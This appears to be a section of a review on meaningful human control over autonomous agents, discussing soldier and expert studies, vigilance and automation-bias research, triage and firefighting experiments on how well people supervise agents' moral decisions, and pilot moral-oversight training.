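For their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers try out a human-robot team in virtual reality, walking through the scene on a treadmill. In the scenario, one team searched for victims after an explosion in a block of flats, while another secretly gathered intelligence on possible attackers. Each team had three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots. The participants returned a week later for a workshop on the values at stake.

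Some of the soldiers said that meaningful human control was important but shouldn't add to their workload by making them approve many of the robot's activities. They felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. They wanted robots to play a supporting role, with people remaining responsible. They also noticed that the robot sees from a height of about 70 centimetres, so it could miss victims or objects that a person standing would see from 180 centimetres. This is an argument for having people and robots watch together, because people don't share at least this blind spot.

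The researchers suggested relying more on instructions given in advance, which would reduce the number of approvals. But the soldiers pointed out that missions rarely go entirely to plan, so such instructions will often not fit the situation. Detailed what-if scenarios might help with deviations people can anticipate.

The study didn't test which team member should do the moral supervision. The researchers hadn't yet chosen a team design pattern, and they deliberately left out robots with moral reasoning, even ones that only recognise morally sensitive situations, because they wanted the soldiers to confront the dilemmas directly. The study had eight participants and didn't compare designs, so its results are best read as a list of what soldiers would want from such a team.

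Experts don't share a clear picture of these systems either. For *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince interviewed twelve experts in philosophy, human factors, engineering and AI, and the military about eight systems, ranging from an ordinary car to a computer virus that attacks nuclear centrifuges. The experts compared three systems at a time, explaining how two were alike and differed from the third. They later rated all eight systems on each contrast they had named.

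The experts produced 156 contrasts. The average overlap between two experts' sets of contrasts was only 0.18, where 0 means they had nothing in common and 1 means they were identical. The experts rated lethality similarly (an average standard deviation of 0.5 on a five-point scale) but disagreed much more about how morally sensitive each system was (1.4). The figure for moral sensitivity is based on very few ratings, because the experts raised it only four times in all. If the disagreement is real, a design team can't assume that its members have the same situations in mind when they agree that a machine should "flag anything morally sensitive".

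### Building consistent sets of patterns

Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) distinguish three options each for what people control, when they control it and who does so, which already gives 27 possible patterns. They discuss five of them. If a team uses several patterns on one mission, the patterns need to be compatible so that everyone knows who is in charge of what.

In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) build patterns from a common scale. They adapted a NASA framework with eight levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a machine that receives only a mission and reports nothing back. The levels apply to four stages of a decision: observing, interpreting, deciding and acting.

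The researchers compared two patterns of human-agent teamwork for uncrewed naval boats. In one, the system proposed tasks and a person chose among them. In the other, the system acted on goals that a person had set, and the person could intervene only after it had started. Two naval experts worked through a scenario that became increasingly urgent, and did not prefer either pattern for the whole scenario. The researchers therefore designed a mixed pattern, in which the boats observe and interpret largely by themselves and carry out routine manoeuvres automatically, but need a person's approval for safety-critical or escalatory actions. Two further experts evaluated this pattern.

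The mixed pattern makes it clearer who does what at each stage, but it has no separate stage for noticing moral stakes. Whoever sorts the actions into critical and routine before the mission does much of the noticing, which creates the same problem as declared lists. If they class following another vessel as routine, the boats could follow a fishing family for hours without asking anyone.

In the detailed version of the pattern, the system carries out a critical action after explicit approval or once a visible countdown expires, so the action can go ahead even if the operator is looking at another screen. A team can lock an action into this mode so that nobody can switch it to autonomous execution during the mission, but as the rule is written, even a locked action could go ahead because nobody objected. For morally sensitive actions, it would be safer to require explicit approval and to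 decide in advance what the boat does if the operator doesn't respond.

Van Tuijn and colleagues label the detailed version a concept and acknowledge that they haven't fully evaluated the claims for the mixed pattern. TU Delft's online collection *Team Design Patterns* describes an earlier scheme that marks patterns as "proto" while they are under construction and "grounded" once they have, for example, been validated in an experiment. Two studies of simulated triage, by van der Waa and colleagues in 2021 and Bosch and colleagues in 2025, have come closest to grounding the four patterns of 2020. Each compared three team designs that gave the agent different amounts of autonomy.

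## How well people do it: workload, attention and experiments with teams

Two of the four patterns from 2020 require a person to watch for hours while little of moral interest happens. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them.

### Watching for rare events

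Norman Mackworth tested sustained attention with a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer moved two steps at once, and the watcher had to press a key. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he reported that people missed about 16% of these double steps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three. Performance held up when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or when an experimenter told them whether they had caught each signal.

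People also miss things because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe and others, 2007) found that when targets were rare, people could still tell them from other objects just as well, but wanted more evidence before reporting one. Some of the misses may have been mistaken key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found far fewer misses when people could correct their last answer, though later experiments with harder images still produced many.

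People can become worse at monitoring when a machine monitors alongside them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some also had an automated aid that announced events, and they knew that the aid could fail but the gauges could not. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded to it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid.

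People are more likely to miss an automated system's failures when they have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, found that people with several tasks caught only 33% of the failures of a consistently reliable system, but 82% if its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to monitor the system caught nearly all of its failures. This is a reason to give the moral supervisor no other work. An operator who writes a report while on standby may miss problems.

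### How far this carries over to moral events

Mackworth could count how many double steps people missed because a double step either happens or doesn't. Moral events have no agreed appearance, so nobody can count how many occurred in a shift without first judging each situation. Percentages from studies of watching dials and screening luggage therefore can't serve as estimates for moral supervision, though the processes behind them may still apply, some more directly than others.

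Declining attention probably affects moral supervision too. An operator who has stopped looking at the screen will miss the civilians under the drone, however morally sensitive he is. Live footage may hold attention for longer than a pointer on a blank dial because it varies more, but it also contains more to follow. Mackworth's second remedy, feedback on performance, is mostly unavailable because a moral supervisor rarely learns of a miss.

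The effect of rarity is harder to judge. People missed tools more often when the tools were rare, but one set of experiments on moral judgement found more false alarms when moral problems were rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked people to decide whether research proposals were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have accepted before.

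The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Wolfe's participants had to find something, while Levari's were shown each proposal and asked about its ethics. A supervisor on a quiet shift might miss some clear cases because he is no longer searching, yet be stricter about the borderline cases he does consider. No experiment has tested both effects together in a human-agent team.

Over-reliance applies most directly to moral supervision, because it depends on what the machine does rather than on what the event looks like. The students with the aid could have checked the gauges, which were always right, but a drone operator has no infallible way to check what is morally at stake.

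### What would count as a miss

To measure how well people supervise an agent's moral judgements, researchers need to define the errors. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) defines them for a robot that keeps the decisions it considers ordinary and passes those it considers morally sensitive to a person. When the robot wrongly classes a sensitive decision as ordinary, the person scores a hit by taking it back and a miss by leaving it with the robot. Taking back a decision that was correctly classed as ordinary is a false alarm.

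They derive two rates from these definitions. The hit rate is the share of wrongly classed decisions that the person takes back. The true discovery rate is the share of the person's interventions that were necessary. If the robot wrongly keeps 20 sensitive decisions, and the person takes back 15 of them along with 45 ordinary ones, the hit rate is 75% (15 of 20) and the true discovery rate is 25% (15 of 60).

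This earlier firefighting study was an online discussion among five experts on meaningful human control, not an experiment, so it has no measured rates. Two argued that the hit rate matters for meaningful human control but that false alarms hardly do. One said that unnecessary interventions still keep the person aware and responsible. All five felt that misses caused by overload show a lack of control. These views are in tension, because 45 unnecessary interventions take up time and attention that the person needs for the other 20 decisions.

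The experts wanted to know why an operator had failed to recognise that a decision was sensitive. They reasoned that an operator who had no way of recognising this should not be blamed for the miss. A miss rate alone doesn't show whether the operator lacked the information or ignored it.

### Triage with an artificial colleague

The 2021 triage study shows how a team can leave people little chance to supervise even when they have the authority to intervene. Van der Waa and colleagues recruited seven health care professionals. The paper calls them ambulance nurses in one place, but describes four as volunteers with triage experience and three as hospital staff. Each assigned simulated patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home treatment. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited.

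The participants first worked alone and then under three team designs, with 16 patients each time:

- The agent gave advice and the person made every decision.
- The agent divided the patients between itself and the person, who could overrule the division.
- The agent made every decision, using priorities that the person had stated beforehand, and the person could only watch.

The researchers had participants think aloud and interviewed them afterwards. The study therefore describes in detail why supervision can fail, but the researchers did not count how many morally sensitive decisions participants overlooked. All participants encountered the designs in the same order, so fatigue may explain some of their discomfort with the last one.

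Many participants changed their minds when the advising agent's recommendation differed from their own opinion. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice came from ten people without medical expertise whom the researchers had asked to sort the patients. The participants had explanations that might have made them question the advice, but most did not read these because of time pressure.

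When the agent divided the patients, five participants found it hard to keep an overview. They felt they had to follow the agent's patients as well as their own, because every bed it filled left one fewer for them. Monitoring therefore replaced much of the workload that the division should have removed. The other two participants felt less pressure because they relied on the agent. Two participants also left patients with the agent without reading its explanations, and all seven said they trusted its decisions.

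The participants could not examine that trust as closely as it warranted. The agent scored each patient 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones or 1 for mild ones, then added or subtracted 0.25 for each of the participant's stated priorities on age, profession, gender and family. Patients who scored 2.5 or more went to intensive care. If a participant had stated a priority on all four, a severely ill patient whom every priority counted against would score 2 and go to an ordinary ward.

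The agent passed patients to the person only when two had equal scores and one bed was left. Without a tie, it would have sent that severely ill patient to the ward without consulting the person. Withholding intensive care on such grounds is clearly a morally sensitive decision, so the person would have been the only safeguard. Van der Waa and colleagues did not report whether such a case arose.

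When the agent decided everything, participants felt uncomfortable and did not feel responsible for what it did. Some lost the motivation to supervise. One complained that reading a single explanation meant missing decisions about three other patients.

### Lower moral load

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) repeated the triage task as a quantitative experiment in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared having to ration beds. The 21 participants were highly educated and had no medical background. Each worked alone first and then under three designs in random order. This time, the person in the middle design chose which patients to give to the agent.

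Participants reported a lower moral load when the agent decided alone than in any other condition, including working without an agent. The researchers define moral load as the effort people put into considering and applying moral principles. They measured it afterwards with questions such as whether participants had been forced into choices they would hesitate over in reality.

Participants reported a lower moral load because they had stopped making the decisions. The decisions were no less serious, since patients still competed for the same three intensive care beds. A lower load might benefit an exhausted doctor, but people could also report one because they no longer noticed the stakes. The measure doesn't separate them from people who recognised the stakes and were glad to be spared the choice.

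The other results show how hard it is to measure control over an agent's moral conduct. Van den Bosch and colleagues measured it in three ways:

1. Felt control did not differ significantly between the conditions, although the seven professionals had felt no control over the autonomous agent. One of the statements asked whether the participant's decisions had led to a good distribution of care. Van den Bosch and colleagues concede that somebody could agree with this without having felt in control.
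2. A medical expert judged which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines. Overall, 54% did. Teams in which the person and the agent divided the patients did best, while people working alone and the autonomous agent did worst.
3. A score from −1 to +1 showed how well decisions matched the priorities that the participant had stated. The averages ran from −0.22 to 0.12, and taken together did not differ from zero.

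There were too few beds for anyone to follow the guidelines throughout, and many participants broke them deliberately, for example by sending a severely ill but fit patient to a ward to save a bed for someone sicker. The 54% is therefore not a miss rate, since a participant who had thought hard about what was at stake could score the same on that patient as one who had overlooked the guideline.

The researchers suspect that their questionnaire didn't capture people's real moral values. The scoring may also be flawed, because the autonomous agent averaged −0.14 even though the researchers had programmed it with each participant's stated priorities. A low score is therefore weak evidence that people didn't apply their priorities.

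*Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), a thesis at Radboud University, comes closer to testing whether people catch an agent's moral errors. In this third triage study, participants received unexplained advice from either a biased or an unbiased agent. Those with the biased agent did not correct for its bias, so their teams' outcomes were biased too.

The thesis suggests that people may be unable to detect such bias. The result doesn't establish this, because people might have noticed something odd and still deferred to the agent, as some of the professionals did in 2021. Bias is also unusually hard to notice one patient at a time, because each piece of advice can look reasonable and the unfairness appears only when somebody compares many patients.

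### The firefighting experiment

The largest team experiment, by Verhagen and colleagues, had 72 participants. They each did two search-and-rescue tasks of up to 15 minutes in a simulated building with 14 offices. One task was with a less autonomous agent, which passed 70.62% of decisions to the person, and the other was with a more autonomous agent, which passed on 18.58%. Participants could take a decision back from the agent or hand one over to it at any time.

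Participants also received one of three kinds of explanation, the same kind from both agents. The basic version described the situation, the options, who would decide and the sensitivity score. The second added a chart showing how much each feature had raised or lowered the score. The third replaced the chart with the possible good and bad consequences of both options.

The researchers logged every intervention, paused each task twice to ask the participants what was going on, and gave out questionnaires on trust, agreement, control and responsibility. They also interviewed 22 of the participants. They had registered their hypotheses in advance.

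Autonomy affected moral trust but not trust in the agents' competence. On a scale from 0 to 7, participants rated the less autonomous agent's morals 5.81 on average and the more autonomous agent's 5.44. They also agreed less with how the more autonomous agent divided the decisions and overrode it more often.

Greater involvement appeared to make it harder for some participants to keep an overview, cope with time pressure and feel comfortable with decisions. The rating that covered these three things was the weakest part of the human control score for 26% of participants with the less autonomous agent, compared with 12% with the more autonomous agent.

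The kind of explanation made no difference to trust, but people who saw possible consequences took back more decisions than those who saw the chart or the basic version. With the more autonomous agent, this gap widened at scores above 4.1, where people who saw consequences intervened more often as the score rose, while the rate in the other groups stayed flat.

Everybody saw the score, so the score alone evidently did little to make people intervene. A firefighter who reads that the exit may become blocked doesn't have to work out what could go wrong, as they would after reading "4.7 out of 6". In the interviews, people who had been shown possible consequences also mentioned human control and responsibility more often as reasons for intervening. One said that an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions.

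However, the overall association between explanation and behaviour was weak (Cramér's V of 0.086, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). The researchers read the pattern at high scores off a graph whose points represent 25 decisions on average, and did not test it separately. Consequences also prompted somewhat more interventions at most lower scores, where the researchers counted intervening as inefficient.

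The researchers also wrote the consequences before the study, using what they knew about the simulation. An agent in a real fire would have to work them out itself, and its explanation would omit any consequence it failed to foresee. The experiment shows that people respond to a good account of the stakes, but it did not test whether an agent can produce one.

The summary of *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) says that people take on greater moral responsibility when agents explain potential consequences. Taking a decision back from an agent is reasonable evidence of that, but the explanations had no significant effect on the experiment's overall score for meaningful human control.

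### Half the participants did not notice the difference

Only 38 of 72 participants (52.78%) noticed that the two agents differed, although they had worked with both within about an hour and one agent passed on nearly four times as many decisions as the other. Operators would probably find it even harder to notice an agent becoming more autonomous after a software update, or gradually over several months. An organisation therefore can't count on its operators to object when somebody raises the threshold for handing over decisions.

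The same figure weakens one of the paper's conclusions, that people prefer more involvement to greater autonomy for the agent. Of the 38 who noticed the difference, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference. Those 22 are 58% of those who noticed but only 31% of the whole sample. The lower trust and agreement ratings support the conclusion better because they come from the whole sample.

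### The nearest thing to a miss rate

Verhagen and colleagues come closest to measuring misses in their results for the more autonomous agent. This agent kept every decision that scored up to 5.0, but the researchers considered 4.2 the appropriate threshold, so they expected participants to take back the decisions that scored between 4.2 and 5.0. On average, participants took back only 26.99% of these, though individuals varied widely. By the definitions from the 2024 focus group, that is a hit rate of 27% and a miss rate of 73%.

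The figure measures how often participants acted on information that was already on the screen. The agent announced each decision together with its score, so participants didn't have to discover that something was at stake. The figure therefore probably doesn't mean that they overlooked 73% of the morally sensitive decisions.

Some of them may have had good reasons not to. The 4.2 threshold comes from other people's average comfort, so a participant who understood the stakes but was comfortable with this agent's judgement counts as having missed the decision. That comfort was not unreasonable, because the agents followed firefighting guidelines and usually rescued everybody.

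The kind of decision also matters. By the score formulas, the recurring choice between searching for victims and containing the fire usually scores between 4.2 and 5.0 when the number of victims is unknown. The agent always chose to search first, as many people would have. Anyone who agreed with that choice had little reason to take over just to give the same order.

Part of the finding that people had more control over the less autonomous agent also results from how the threshold is used to measure control. The score for meaningful human control depends on each person's weakest rating, and one of those ratings falls when people leave decisions above 4.1 with the agent. The less autonomous agent had already handed over every decision above 3.5, so people could not lose points this way by failing to intervene. That rating was the weakest for 19% of participants with the more autonomous agent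 and for 1% with the other.

Researchers could replay the task afterwards and ask participants which decisions they considered morally sensitive, so that the threshold for sensitivity doesn't have to come from elsewhere. If participants call a decision sensitive in the replay but left it to the agent without thinking about it at the time, they missed it by their own standard. They might still overlook the same things in the replay, so an independent panel would also have to rate the decisions.

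### What the experiments measured and whom they tested

| Study | Participants | What it measured | Misses of morally sensitive situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Waa and colleagues, triage | 7 health care professionals | Felt control and responsibility, views on explanations | Not measured |
| Van den Bosch and colleagues, triage | 21 people without medical background | Moral load, felt control, compliance with guidelines and stated values, patients' survival | Not measured |
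| *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, triage | People working with a biased or unbiased agent | Whether the team's outcomes were biased | Indirectly, as failure to correct a bias |
| Verhagen and colleagues, focus group | 5 experts | Opinions on how to measure control | Defined but not measured |
| Verhagen and colleagues, firefighting experiment | 72 people from a university and personal contacts | Trust, agreement, interventions, components of control | Indirectly, as decisions above 4.2 left with the agent |

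High trust and agreement don't show how well people supervise a robot. *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, a student project by Negrila at Delft University of Technology, found consistently high trust and few disagreements with the robot. One would see the same results if the robot decided well and people checked it carefully, or if nobody checked it at all.

None of the experiments recreated the conditions in which attention fails, because the rounds were short and full of moral choices. In the firefighting tasks, about 70% of decisions scored above 3.5. A surveillance operator may wait hours for a moral choice. People's miss rates could be higher on a real shift than in these simulations, but we can't tell from them by how much.

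Another limit of the firefighting experiment is that its participants weren't firefighters. Most of the 72 were between 25 and 34, and 44 had a master's degree. Verhagen and colleagues defend the sample by pointing out that it varied in gender, attitude to risk, trust in technology and utilitarian views. That variety helps with differences in moral outlook, but it doesn't make up for the lack of firefighting experience.

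Experience could change the results in either direction. Firefighters know what a rising temperature means for the people inside, so they might recognise stakes that a student would overlook. But they have also seen many such fires, and routine can make people stop noticing the moral side of a decision, as happened to Ford's recall coordinator. The seven professionals in the first triage study showed over-reliance, but seven people are too few to compare with any other group.

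Most firefighting robots are still remotely controlled, so today's crews have little experience of handing moral decisions to a robot. With practice, they might judge better how far to trust it, especially if they work closely with it. Verhagen's dissertation reports early evidence that people judge an agent's reliability better after acting jointly with it. An operator on standby would get little of that practice.

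### Training people to supervise

If people supervise poorly, an organisation can change the team or train the person. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* describes training through structured group sessions, which are inspired by how early monastic communities made decisions and are meant to develop moral judgement instead of teaching rules. Its two researchers ran three pilots between June and December 2024, with 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan, 20 participants in a workshop on AI ethics and 15 university students.

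Each session began with a description of an AI system, such as an assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents. Participants wrote down possible risks or recommendations and chose the one that mattered most to them. They then sat in a circle and took turns reading their choices aloud, without comment, while the others took notes. Next, everyone picked a recommendation someone else had made. The employees had four hours and then agreed on a shortlist in small groups. The other two pilots lasted 90 minutes and left out that stage.

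On a five-point scale, the employees gave the exercise 4.8 for usefulness and 4.2 for stimulating ethical reflection, and all of them fully agreed that practising their moral abilities was useful in their profession. They raised concerns that a check of the software's performance could easily miss, such as that colleagues might talk to each other less. The company used a report of the session in developing the assistant.

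The workshop participants, who knew the field, tended to fall back on stock phrases such as "human in the loop". The researchers suggest that the participants engaged with the problem more abstractly because the system, a fictional university tutor, didn't affect them. This matters for training supervisors, because people can learn the vocabulary of AI ethics without examining the case in front of them any more closely.

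Listening to others can widen what a person considers, but agreeing on priorities can narrow it again. One student said they would have put sustainability first if working alone, but the group focused on shared concerns such as data privacy. Some workshop participants also worried that the final selection would lose marginal views. The company session partly guarded against this, because participants were instructed to look for isolated perspectives as well as popular ones.

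The pilots do not show that the exercises make anyone a better moral supervisor. The evidence consists of worksheets, feedback and observations by the researchers, who also led the sessions. The researchers did not test whether participants noticed more afterwards than before, or more than people without training. Participants also knew they were there to find ethical risks and had time to think about one system, whereas a drone operator has to notice a moral problem unprompted while doing something else. The researchers say such exercises need regular practice to have a real effect, but each pilot was a single session.

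Research on rare targets suggests a form of training that would be easier to evaluate. In the 2007 luggage experiments, short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets later, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. Airport security uses a related method, in which software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and shows screeners whether they caught them.

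A drone team could insert recorded scenes into training flights in the same way, mixing morally sensitive scenes with ordinary ones, and count the misses and false alarms before and after a course. People from outside the team should help choose the scenes, because otherwise the operators would learn to recognise only what their own organisation already regards as a moral problem.
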